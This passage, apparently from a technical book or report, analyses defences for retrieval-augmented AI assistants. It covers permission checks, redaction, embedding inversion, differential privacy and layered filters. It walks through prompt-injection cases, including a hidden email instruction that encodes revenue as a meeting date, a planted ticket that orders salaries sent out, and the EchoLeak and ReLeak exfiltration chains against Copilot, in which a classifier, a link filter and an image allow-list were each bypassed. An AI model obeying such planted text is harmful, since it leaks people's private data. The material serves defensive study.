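An assistant often writes text that someone other than its user will read. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. Bob has hidden an instruction in the email to give a project's revenue as a meeting date. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it.

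A filter that looks for confidential figures would miss this, because the reply contains only a date. The permission check would also pass, since Alice may read her own mailbox. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking everyone involved. For a set of participants U, the system may use only

{d ∈ D : P(u, d) = permit for every u in U}.

Bob isn't allowed to read the revenue figure, so it never enters the prompt and the model can't encode it. The rule's main advantage over a detector is that the system doesn't have to recognise Bob's instruction as hostile. For shared channels and documents with several authors, the same rule requires the system to check the permissions of everyone who can read the result.

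However, people often write emails to tell somebody something they don't know. When a support agent answers a customer's question about refunds, the assistant needs the staff wiki, which the customer can't read. Bhatt and colleagues let the system ask the user for consent to use such a source. This is more useful than asking Alice to check the draft, because a request to use the revenue report in a reply about a meeting would look odd to her. But a support agent who has to approve the refund page 50 times a day will soon approve everything. The company could reduce these requests by marking that page as suitable for customers.

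The paper uses examples to argue for this rule but doesn't measure how many legitimate answers it would block. The guarantee also covers only people the system knows are involved.

### A correct check and a planted instruction

An attacker doesn't have to be a participant. In the earlier example, the personnel officer's question about pay disputes brings back both a salary record and a customer's ticket. The sentence planted in the ticket could tell the assistant to send any pay figures to an outside address.

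| Question | Answer | Does the system check? |
|---|---|---|
| May the officer read the salary record? | Yes | Yes |
| May the officer read the ticket? | Yes | Yes |
| May the customer read the salary record? | No | No |

Both checks give the right result, and both chunks enter the prompt. If the model follows the customer's sentence and the assistant can send a message or load an outside image, the salary information leaves the company. The assistant carries out the instruction with the officer's rights, so it is again a confused deputy, and a more accurate permission check wouldn't help. Checking the participants wouldn't help either, because the officer is the only one.

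Researchers at Cato AI Labs demonstrated three related attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named ReLeak. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls them zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to open or click anything. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacker sends an email, which stays in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it for a legitimate request. Copilot then sends private data to the attacker's server through an image address, a link in a saved file or a piece of code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks. EchoLeak had worked in much the same way a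 year earlier.

The company could add the missing check from the table by treating the author of every retrieved chunk as a participant. The system would then keep a salary record out of any prompt that contains a customer's ticket. This check is too strict for everyday support work, as is the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, so the company might reserve the check for its most sensitive documents.

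Separating the corpus by department wouldn't keep outsiders' text apart from employees' text, because the personnel files also contain applicants' CVs. The system has to rely on a record of who wrote each chunk, and that record can be wrong too. If an employee saves a report to the shared drive without noticing a hidden instruction in it, the system could treat the instruction as text written by the employee.

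## What does redacting the corpus remove, and what does it leave behind?

Permission checks control who may read a file, but they don't limit what a reader does with it. At the company in the example, all staff may read all support tickets, and customers put addresses, health complaints and card numbers in them. A support agent who is leaving for a competitor, or anyone who steals the agent's password, can ask the assistant for these details. An attacker can also plant a sentence in a ticket that makes the assistant look them up in the agent's name. The permission check passes in all three cases. If the company has already removed the card numbers, none of these people can get them this way.

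In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much text someone can copy out of a RAG system just by asking questions. They tested six published attacks on 14 language models and four document collections, with 200 questions per attack. Each attack varies the subject of its questions so that the search keeps returning new chunks, and adds an instruction that gets the model to repeat them.

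The most successful attack on a collection of Enron emails, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the answers, copied 88.3% of the most that 200 questions could return. If each search returns five chunks, the maximum is 1,000 chunks, so the attack would copy 883. This is a small part of a large corpus, but a busy support agent might ask 200 questions in a fortnight without anybody noticing.

The amount copied roughly equaled the share of new chunks that the searches returned multiplied by the share of questions for which the model repeated them. With DeepSeek-V3, the same attack on the same emails still reached 75% of the possible chunks, but the model repeated them for only 12% of the questions. The product is 9%, and the measured amount was 6.8%. Models that scored higher on an instruction-following test tended to leak more (correlation 0.58), so upgrading the model may make copying easier.

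In a test on financial documents, a filter for suspicious questions cut every attack's success rate to 2% or less, but when Zhang and colleagues disguised the request as an ordinary task, up to 60% got through. A second filter, which blocked answers that closely matched the retrieved text, still let up to 30% through. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that blocking copied wording also leaves the facts exposed to paraphrase.

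### One record, six ways

Redaction can mean several different operations. The table applies them to an invented personnel record.

| Method | What the assistant can retrieve |
|---|---|
| None | Dilys Probert, senior engineer, Cardiff, earns £94,200. Off sick 3–28 March for back surgery. |
| Leaving the document out | Nothing |
| Deleting spans | , senior engineer, earns . Off sick for back surgery. |
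| Placeholders | [NAME], senior engineer, [PLACE], earns [AMOUNT]. Off sick [DATES] for back surgery. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Employee 417, senior engineer, Cardiff, earns £94,200. Off sick 3–28 March for back surgery. |
| Generalising | An engineer in Wales earns £90,000–£100,000. Off sick for several weeks in spring for an operation. |
| Synthetic replacement | Hannah Voss, senior engineer, Norwich, earns £88,700. Off sick 9–30 May for a knee operation. |

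Leaving the document out is the safest choice, and it doesn't require a program to find every sensitive word, but then the personnel officer can't use the assistant for personnel questions.

Deleting spans leaves gaps that a model may not detect or may fill with a guess. Placeholders avoid this by showing what kind of information is missing.

With consistent pseudonyms, Dilys Probert is "Employee 417" in every document, so the assistant can still add up her sick days across records. But anyone who works out from one document that Employee 417 is Probert can then identify her in all the others. The company also has to protect the list that matches names to numbers.

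A generalised record is still true but less precise. A retrieval system can use it to answer a question about engineers' pay in general, but not about a particular engineer's pay.

Synthetic text reads naturally but is false. If the personnel officer asks about pay in Norwich, the assistant will report £88,700 as a real salary. The company would have protected the record's confidentiality but lost its integrity. Synthetic replacement therefore suits software testing better than an assistant that people rely on for facts.

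### Where to redact

The company also has to choose when to redact.

| When | Where the original text remains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before indexing | Source system | The search can't use what was removed |
| After retrieval, before the model reads | Source system and index | Every question has to wait for the redaction |
| In the finished answer | Source system, index and prompt | The model has already received the secret |

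Redacting after retrieval, rather than before indexing, lets the company change its rules without rebuilding the index and apply different rules to different people. For example, a line manager could see the dates of Dilys Probert's leave but not the reason, while the personnel officer could see both.

*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tested this approach with rules in plain English, such as an instruction to hide doctors' names. During indexing, the system attaches each rule to the chunks closest to it in meaning. After a search, a separate call to a language model redacts the retrieved chunks according to the most relevant rules. That call doesn't include the user's question, so the user can't use the question to persuade the model not to redact. Another call then answers the question from the redacted text.

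They compared this with a single prompt containing the rules, the original chunks and the question. The test used 20 short synthetic articles and two small open models. The table shows the average share of relevant rules that the answers satisfied.

| | Ordinary question | Question with an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the same prompt | 50% | 20% |
| Separate call rephrases the text | 73% | 59% |
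| Separate call masks spans | 83% | 78% |

Separating the two steps clearly helps, especially against an injected instruction. But even the best version broke about one rule in six without an attack. Its answers also included somewhat less of the harmless information the researchers wanted, scoring 0.60 for completeness compared with 0.69 for the single prompt. The privacy figures may be too favourable, because the test checked for particular words, such as a doctor's surname, and would have passed an answer that made the doctor's identity obvious in other words. Larger models would probably redact more accurately, though the researchers didn't test any.

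Al Masoud and colleagues assume that nobody has planted text in the corpus. The company can't assume this, because a customer could write a ticket that instructs the redacting model to leave everything in. Since *SD-RAG* joins the retrieved chunks before redacting them, that instruction could also expose the salary record next to the ticket. Redacting each chunk in its own call would limit the damage to the ticket itself, but would take more calls. A conventional detector, which only labels spans as sensitive or not, would be safer still because it doesn't follow instructions.

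Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared redacting the documents with redacting the answers. They used 300 news articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4o-mini summarised each document and, in a separate task, listed the private information in it. The same model then scored how much private information the lists revealed, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100.

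To measure usefulness, the researchers compared each summary with one made without redaction. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order, from 0 to 1. These are the results for two of the six methods:

| Method and documents | Leak score, documents redacted | Leak score, answers redacted | Shared wording, documents redacted | Shared wording, answers redacted |
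|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, news | 8 | 23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Deletion, emails | 31 | 38 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Deletion, court cases | 40 | 57 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Synthetic, news | 14 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic, emails | 30 | 18 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic, court cases | 34 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Deletion leaked less when the researchers applied it to the documents, and synthetic replacement leaked less when they applied it to the answers. Neither method removed all the sensitive information, and deleting the detected names, dates and places from court cases still gave a leak score of 40.

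Bodea and colleagues conclude that redacting answers with simple methods gives the best balance of privacy and usefulness. But their measure of shared wording favours this conclusion, because a redacted answer is the original summary with some words removed, so almost all of its wording matches. A model given a redacted document writes a new summary, which may make the same points in different words. They also used embeddings to compare the summaries' meanings. By that measure, deletion scored 0.79 to 0.82 for documents and 0.80 to 0.86 for answers, so redacting documents probably reduces usefulness much less than it appears to in the table.

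The leak score also counts only what appears in the answer. In one of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, the data left through code that the assistant ran, so redacting the answer would not have stopped the leak. Because the company's assistant reads text from outsiders, this is a strong reason to redact before the model reads anything.

### Why masking names harms the search

In their study, Bodea and colleagues fetched each document by its label, so they couldn't measure one of the main drawbacks of early redaction, which is that the search may no longer find the right document.

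Suppose the personnel officer asks when Dilys Probert will return from sick leave, and the index holds 1,000 personnel chunks. By the BM25 formula given earlier, a name that appears in only one chunk has a keyword search weight of 6.50, while "leave" has a weight of only 0.51 if it appears in 600 chunks. Masking the name removes the word that identifies the right chunk, so the search has to rely on common words like "leave". Embeddings have a similar problem, because records that differed mainly in their names become nearly identical once every name is "[NAME]".

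Consistent pseudonyms can repair some of this. The system can look up the name in the officer's question, replace it with "Employee 417" and search for that. This should work well for keyword search but less well for embedding search, since an arbitrary number carries little meaning.

In *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from redacting a collection of medical consultations and one of workplace emails. They compared results for the same questions on the original and redacted collections, using three embedding models. They also tested their own method, TRIP-RAG, which masks only some of the names, dates and other details that a detector finds.

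| Agreement with the original search | Medical, top result | Medical, top five | Emails, top result | Emails, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every detected detail masked | 42–43% | 51–52% | 74–78% | 41–46% |
| TRIP-RAG | 61–72% | 68–78% | 92–94% | 70–74% |

TRIP-RAG gives each detail e a score:

Ψ(e) = privacy risk − 0.5 × topical relevance − 0.4 × change in meaning.

The privacy risk is how much less revealing the passage becomes when the detail is masked, as estimated by a model trained on 200 labelled examples. Topical relevance is how close the detail's embedding is to the document's. The last term is how far the document's embedding moves when the detail is masked. The system masks a detail if its score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2675 for the emails.

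Suppose Dilys Probert's name has a privacy risk of 0.6, a relevance of 0.3 and a change in meaning of 0.2. Its score is 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.37, so the system masks it. If "back surgery" has values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, its score is 0.4 − 0.25 − 0.16 = −0.01, so the system leaves it in. The record stays easy to find, but it still contains a medical detail, partly because that detail is what the record is about.

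In one of the paper's examples, a 32-year-old man asks whether three named medicines could help him and his wife conceive. TRIP-RAG replaces his age and sex with general terms and keeps the names of the medicines. Full masking replaces each name with "a medication", which makes the consultation useless to anyone with a similar question.

TRIP-RAG reduced the rate at which an extraction attack obtained private details from 23% to 17% for the medical collection and from 63% to 33% for the emails. Zhu and colleagues describe the protection as comparable to full anonymisation, but their table of leakage rates has no figures for full masking. The experiment shows that selective masking makes documents easier to find than full masking does, but it doesn't show how much privacy is lost in exchange.

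### What detectors miss

Every method except leaving out the whole document depends on a detector to find the sensitive spans. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) trained and compared several in *PRvL*. On text similar to the detectors' training data, the best found about 98% of the personal details. On an English dataset from another source, the four tested found only 69 to 78%. One of the four, an older type that labels words instead of writing text, fell from 98% to 74%, and about a third of what it masked in that dataset wasn't personal information.

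A company's tickets and personnel files will also differ from a detector's training data, so the published figure for familiar text is probably too optimistic. But suppose a detector does find 99% of identifiers, and the corpus contains 100,000 of them. It misses

100,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 1,000.

If a corpus contains 100,000 identifiers, a detector with 99% recall would miss 1,000 of them, and one with 70% recall would miss 30,000. Suppose the identifiers are spread evenly over 5,000 records, with 20 in each. At 99% recall, if errors are independent, the chance of catching all 20 in a record is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 900 records would still contain at least one identifier. In practice the errors would cluster in unusual names and badly scanned pages, so fewer records would contain missed identifiers, but those records would contain more of them.

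These counts can understate the effect of a single miss. If one note mentions "Employee 417 (Dilys)", it reveals that every other record labelled "Employee 417" is about Dilys. The company should search the redacted corpus for every name on its staff list, which catches many of the errors with little effort. It can't do the same for people it has no list of, such as relatives whom employees mention in emails.

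*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 200 documents, including emails, medical forms and legal papers. It scored 35 models on how much of the definitely sensitive text they masked, with penalties for masking harmless text or marking boundaries badly. In a simple case, a model that masks nine of ten sensitive items and two harmless ones scores 9 / (10 + 2) = 0.75.

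The best large models, which edited the documents with file tools, averaged 0.71. OpenAI's small Privacy Filter, which a company can run on its own machines, scored 0.58. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. On the part of the benchmark that human volunteers also redacted, the large models averaged 0.81 and the volunteers' majority decisions scored 0.77. Having a person check the output therefore doesn't guarantee correct redaction either, particularly after the first few hundred pages.

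### What makes a detail sensitive

The volunteers masked 89% of the items labeled in the benchmark as sensitive in every situation, such as passwords, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depends on the situation. Some volunteers masked nearly all of the second kind, and others masked hardly any.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues explain this with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who holds it, why, and in what setting. A detector trained to find phone numbers treats a harmless number in a public directory the same as that number in a medical record, where it reveals that its owner is a patient.

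Better training can't settle cases people disagree on, so the company has to write down its own rules. It might, for example, keep job titles in tickets but remove them from sickness records. The benchmark scores each document by itself, whereas an assistant also has to account for who is asking and what that person already knows.

A colleague may recognise Dilys Probert even if the detector finds every name. Suppose the company has 400 employees, 40 of them in Cardiff. Eight of those are senior engineers, and only one was away for most of March. A record that mentions the office, the job and the dates therefore identifies one person without a name. A colleague who remembers the absence can then learn the reason for it and Probert's salary.

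Generalising details makes people harder to identify because each description fits more of them. One classic standard, k-anonymity, requires every combination of identifying details to fit at least k people. Zhu and colleagues point out that it suits tables with fixed columns better than free text, where almost any phrase can identify someone.

*SD-RAG* also tested a form of generalisation in which the model answered from summaries instead of the original chunks. The share of rules obeyed rose from 74% to 81%, but the completeness score fell from 0.64 to 0.53.

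Redacting after retrieval allows another kind of re-identification. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of a police database that hides the names of people who committed minor offences. Someone who knows it contains only one John Doe asks what offence John Doe committed, and gets the answer that a man didn't pay for parking. The name is missing from the answer, but the search used it to select the record, so the questioner can be fairly sure the man is John Doe.

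The curious engineer could use the same trick if the permission check failed and the system masked only names. Asked what Dilys Probert earns, the assistant would reply that a senior engineer earns £94,200. Masking the salary as well would prevent this. Removing the name before indexing would also prevent it, because the search would have no name to match, but early redaction is inconvenient for the personnel officer for the same reason.

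### Copies that redaction doesn't reach

Redacting a chunk doesn't redact other copies of its text. These may remain in the source system, cached answers, the assistant's weekly summaries and the logs used to trace bad answers. Those logs need the same protection as the personnel files.

The index may also contain an embedding of the original text, and a program can partly turn that embedding back into words. The program guesses a text, embeds the guess, measures its distance from the stored embedding, and revises the guess to reduce that distance.

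In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used an existing program of this kind, Vec2Text, on embeddings that users had supposedly deleted. From 98 short biographies of living people, it recovered 26% of the personal names and 46% of the places. From 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered half of the surnames and 28% of the diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. When the researchers gave it random numbers instead of embeddings, 42% of its outputs contained somebody's name, but none matched a surname in the test data, so the correct surnames were not lucky guesses.

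The program did much worse on other material. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers retrained it on clinical text, and almost nothing from embeddings made by OpenAI's model. The OpenAI result suggests that the program often can't invert other models' embeddings, though one trained for those embeddings might do better. Chakraborttii and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, because the reconstructed texts scored as similar to the originals when compared using three other models. That comparison tests the quality of the reconstructions, not whether the program can invert those models' embeddings. The company should keep embeddings as confidential as the text they came from, but it shouldn't expect an attacker to recover half of its employees' surnames.

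Deleting an embedding from a vector database may not remove it. Many of these databases store embeddings in a graph that links each one to its near neighbours, and searches follow these links. Removing an embedding would break paths that other searches need, so the database often marks it as deleted and hides it from the results.

The researchers stored 5,000 embeddings in ChromaDB, deleted 500 and then read the index file directly. All 500 were still there, virtually unchanged. The type of FAISS index they tested has no delete function. In Weaviate, the files grew slightly after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings remained, but the researchers couldn't read the storage format to confirm this.

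An ordinary user of the assistant can't carry out this attack, because it requires the raw files. A dishonest administrator might have them, and so might somebody who finds a backup in badly configured cloud storage. At the speed the researchers measured, an attacker with the files could process a million embeddings in under nine hours on one graphics card.

Suppose the company indexes its personnel files and later replaces each chunk with a redacted version. The old embeddings may stay in the index until the company rebuilds it. A rebuild removes them from the live index but not from last month's backup.

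Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting deleted embeddings and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced recovery to zero. The key must be unrecoverable, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on the disk. They acknowledge that this method doesn't protect anything an attacker copied earlier. The simplest precaution is to redact the text before the pipeline first embeds it, so that no embedding of the original ever exists.

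### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about one person, whatever the attacker already knows. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The number δ allows for a small chance of failure, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including Dilys Probert's record can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Versions of differential privacy for text often protect a single word or document instead of a person. One rewriting method that Bodea and colleagues tested used ε = 150 or more, which makes the factor at least about 10⁶⁵. That bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee, so any protection has to come from the rewriting itself, which needs testing like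 any other redaction.

Stronger guarantees require more noise, which quickly damages retrieval. When Chakraborttii and colleagues added noise to embeddings at ε = 100, only 56% of the correct top-ten results remained, and at ε = 10 only 0.4% did. They argue that noise doesn't fully prevent text recovery because the reconstructed texts still shared some wording with the originals, with a ROUGE-L score of about 0.07. But the score was the same when the noise was thousands of times stronger and had wiped out the embedding, so 0.07 is probably just the score for unrelated English text. The noise does seem to stop the reconstruction, but it also stops the search from working.

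Differential privacy is much better suited to totals and averages. Suppose a manager wants the average salary of 80 senior engineers, whose salaries all lie between zero and £200,000. Changing one person's salary can move the average by at most £200,000 / 80 = £2,500. A standard method for ε = 1 adds random noise with an average size of £2,500, which hides any one engineer's salary but still gives the manager a usable figure. The company would calculate this figure from the payroll database, so the assistant would not need to retrieve any personnel records.

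## How much protection do the layers give together?

Validation, permission checks and redaction each protect against some attacks but do nothing about others. The table compares four layers of defence against five attacks on the example company.

| Attack | Checks at ingestion | Permission check | Checks on retrieved chunks | Redaction before indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact: a ticket gives the refund period as 90 days | Limit it | No effect | Limit it | No effect |
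| Planted instruction: a ticket tells the assistant to send out salaries | Limit it | Limits what it can reach | Limit it | Limits what it can steal |
| Curious insider: an engineer asks what a colleague earns | No effect | Stops it, if the labels are right | No effect | Limits it |
| Extracting reader: a support agent copies out the tickets | No effect | Limits it to what the agent may read | No effect | Limits it |
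| Stolen index: a thief has a backup of the index files | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits it |

Only the permission check stops any of these attacks completely, and it depends on correct labels. Nine of the table's 20 cells show a layer having no effect, so a company with four layers may have only one or two that help against a particular attacker. Mu and colleagues warn that a failure at any one stage can compromise the security of a whole RAG system. That is most plausible for the stolen index, where only redaction helps.

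"Limits" in the table covers a wide range of results. Against false facts, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes RAGDefender, a filter that looks for planted passages among the search results. On Natural Questions, with ten planted passages for every genuine one, it reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 18%. Against a reader who tries to extract data, Zhang and colleagues include two optional checks that are not in the table, one that can block or rewrite a suspicious question and one that inspects the finished answer.

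The company can also encrypt its embeddings. Liu and colleagues cite a method that preserves the distances between embeddings, so search still works. With this method, the match between the original text and the text recovered from the embeddings fell from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale of shared wording. Encryption helps only if someone steals the index, because the assistant can still quote every chunk to whoever asks.

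### One question through every layer

In the earlier example, a personnel officer asks about pay disputes, and a customer's ticket contains a planted instruction for the assistant to send any pay figures to an outside address.

At ingestion, the pipeline finds no hidden text in the ticket, and an injection classifier misses the injected sentence. Redaction replaces the customer's card number but leaves the sentence, which contains no personal details. In the personnel files, redaction removes medical details and keeps the salaries, because the officers need them.

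The search returns ten chunks: eight personnel records, a wiki page on how to appeal a pay decision, and the ticket. The officer is allowed to read all ten, so the permission check removes nothing. A filter that detects groups of planted chunks misses the ticket because it is the only planted chunk. The prompt now contains eight salaries and a customer's instruction to send them elsewhere.

A current model will probably ignore the instruction. If the model follows it and the assistant can send messages or load outside images, the assistant may leak the salaries.

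If an engineer asks the same question, the permission check removes the eight personnel records, even if the attack has gone undetected. The ticket remains, so the customer's instruction still reaches the model, but the prompt contains no salaries to send.

### Multiplying the miss rates

The usual case for layering rests on multiplication. Suppose three filters miss 10%, 20% and 30% of hostile documents. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

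0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each of 500 varied documents has an independent 0.6% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 95%.

The documents have to vary, because a fixed filter gives the same result for the same text every time.

The filters' misses are also unlikely to be independent. A ticket that states a false refund period in ordinary prose can pass both a perplexity filter and an injection classifier because nothing in its wording is unusual. Pathak and Sharma's ordinary-looking documents had the same advantage. In the worst case, every document that passes the strictest filter also passes the other two. Then 10% get through, and an attacker needs 29 documents for a 95% chance that at least one does.

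The company can improve these odds by closing an account the first time the filters block one of its documents. On average, the filters stop 497 of the 500 documents, so an attacker with one account succeeds only if the first document gets through, which has a 0.6% chance. The attacker then needs hundreds of accounts, which may be easy to get on a support portal that accepts any email address. Closing accounts this quickly would also lock out honest customers, about three a day at the 1% false-positive rate in the earlier example.

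Repeated questions don't weaken a permission rule. The engineer can ask about a colleague's salary in 500 different ways and the rule will withhold the record every time, because it depends only on the user and the label. Arceo and Narsing's injected questions failed for this reason. Repeated questions can reveal labeling mistakes, though. If one salary record in a thousand has the wrong label, an engineer who asks about everybody may eventually come across it, and the rule will then release it whenever somebody asks.

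### Three layers in every combination

In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a layered framework for RAG chatbots and measured how well each combination of its layers worked. Question screening checks the user's input for known attack phrases and runs it through a trained classifier. Source tagging labels each part of the prompt with its origin, adds an instruction that retrieved text can't override the developer, and scans the retrieved chunks for known attack phrases. Answer auditing looks for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's assigned role.

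The researchers tested a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents, using GPT-4o and two small open models. Nine-tenths of the 5,080 samples mentioned in the abstract were for training and tuning. The test used 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. The right-hand column below is calculated from the single-layer results, assuming each layer blocks the same share of attacks regardless of the other layers.

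| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| Question screening | 44.2% | |
| Source tagging | 51.8% | |
| Answer auditing | 38.6% | |
| Screening and tagging | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Screening and auditing | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Tagging and auditing | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

Together, the three layers reduce the attack success rate by less than the sum of their individual effects. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the layers used alone reduce it by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, while the full framework reduces it by 60.1. They nevertheless conclude that the combined effect exceeds the sum, which was impossible because the rate was only 71.4% with no layers in place.

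The framework did better than independent layers would have. A likely reason is that the layers inspect different things, so an attack that one misses isn't especially likely to get past the next. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of layers instead of adding a second filter of the same kind.

The result is weaker evidence about a poisoned corpus. Only 100 of the 284 attacks arrived in documents, which question screening doesn't check. The framework has two layers against an attack in the customer's ticket. The attackers also didn't know the defence, yet 32 of the 284 attacks still succeeded. Someone who picked ten attacks at random would have about a 70% chance of including at least one that worked.

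Adding layers should also increase the share of harmless questions blocked by mistake. Ahmed and colleagues report that the full framework blocked 4.8% of harmless questions, slightly fewer than question screening alone (5.1%). They attribute this to source tagging keeping injections away from the answer audit, but harmless questions contain no injections. Question screening also runs first, so the full framework should block at least the 5.1% that screening blocks. If the three layers made their mistakes independently, they would block 1 − (0.949 × 0.987 × 0.933), or about 12.6%, of harmless questions. A company that copies this design should measure the rate on its own questions.

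### When one layer undoes another

Layers can also interfere with each other. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences for AI agents in 66 set-ups, with between zero and four defences active at once. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, carried out office tasks while hostile instructions arrived in the content it read.

Without a defence, the agent completed 80% of the harmless tasks and attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. A pair of defences, which put delimiters around content and restricted which tools the agent could use, reduced attack success to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of the harmless tasks. A stack of four defences reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 5% of the harmless tasks. The attacks on this stack failed largely because the agent never used a tool that changes anything in the attacked runs.

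The larger stack also wasn't safer when the researchers tailored the attacks to each set of defences. The attack success rate was 8% against both stacks.

Chen and colleagues examined the 38 harmless tasks that failed under the four defences and attributed 30 of the failures to interactions between the defences. One defence marked untrusted text, and the markers could trigger needless cleaning or corrupt a file's identifier. Another removed text that a later check needed to confirm that an action served the user's request. Changing how the defences passed information along raised completion from 5% to 35%, with attack success still at zero, but the undefended agent completed more than twice as many tasks.

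A retrieval pipeline can have similar conflicts. Suppose an attacker files ten tickets from different accounts, each asking the company to send a refund to the same bank account. A check on the original text could detect the repeated account number, but if redaction runs first, the check receives only a placeholder in all ten tickets. Redaction also makes legitimate records more alike, so a filter that looks for groups of similar documents might flag them. The pipeline should therefore check the original text, store the results with the chunk and then redact the text. The original needs secure storage while the checks run.

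Permission filtering may also raise a planted chunk's rank. Suppose the system passes the five highest-scoring chunks to the model. For a question about pay, four salary records score between 0.86 and 0.92, two wiki pages score 0.80 and 0.79, and a planted ticket scores 0.78. If the personnel officer asks, the ticket ranks seventh and does not reach the model. If the engineer asks, the permission check removes the salary records, so the ticket moves up to third and reaches the model.

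This is an inference from how ranking works, not a measured result. If it holds, the users with the least access see the most planted text, and a vote among their chunks includes fewer untampered chunks. The company can reduce the effect by setting a minimum relevance score and leaving places empty when too few chunks reach it. The limit on customer-written chunks suggested earlier would also help.

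### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a real case of several layers failing in turn. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards the attack bypassed.

Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but it let the email through because the email was worded like an ordinary request to its human recipient. The email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot's search retrieved it in response to a question from the employee. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put private data into a web address in its answer. A filter was supposed to remove outside links, but it didn't recognise one of the standard ways of writing them.

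At that point, the employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers used an image instead, which the employee's program loaded automatically. Another safeguard allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from elsewhere on request, and the data left through that service.

The permission check had worked, since Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. But it used the employee's rights to act for the sender, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

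Aim Security had a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The public learned of it on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it, and customers didn't have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

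The safeguards checked the email's wording, the form of the link and the address of the image. Checking different parts of an attack usually makes layers stronger, but it also let the researchers work on one obstacle at a time. With the three filters that miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attempts, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs about 167 attempts on average (1 / 0.006). An attacker who can see which filter stopped each attempt, and can change one part without spoiling the others, needs about 18 (10 + 5 + 3.3). A company should therefore avoid telling outsiders which check rejected their text.

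Microsoft (2025) describes a defence that combines marking of untrusted text, detection, user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of extracting data. The fixed rules would stop a repeat of EchoLeak regardless of the email's wording, but they cover only known routes, and Cato AI Labs found three more in 2026. In its guidance on indirect prompt injection, Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine detectors, which work some of the time, with fixed rules.

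### Labels that follow the text

A fixed rule can also depend on what the model has already read. This approach, called information-flow control, attaches two labels to every piece of text. An integrity label records whether the text is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. *SPA* (2026) traces the two labels to classic security models, Biba for integrity and Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality.

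When texts come together in a prompt, the system combines their labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the rule for integrity, which is that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If the confidentiality labels list permitted readers, the combined text may go only to people on every list:

readers(prompt) = readers(chunk 1) ∩ readers(chunk 2) ∩ …

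For the officer's question about pay disputes, the prompt is labeled untrusted because it contains the customer's ticket, and restricted to personnel officers because it contains salary records. Before each action, a program compares these labels with what the action allows. It blocks a message to the customer's address because the recipient isn't a personnel officer. It also blocks wiki edits if the company requires trusted input for them, but it lets the officer see an answer. The same limits apply whether or not the model has obeyed instructions in the ticket, so the program doesn't need to detect whether it has.

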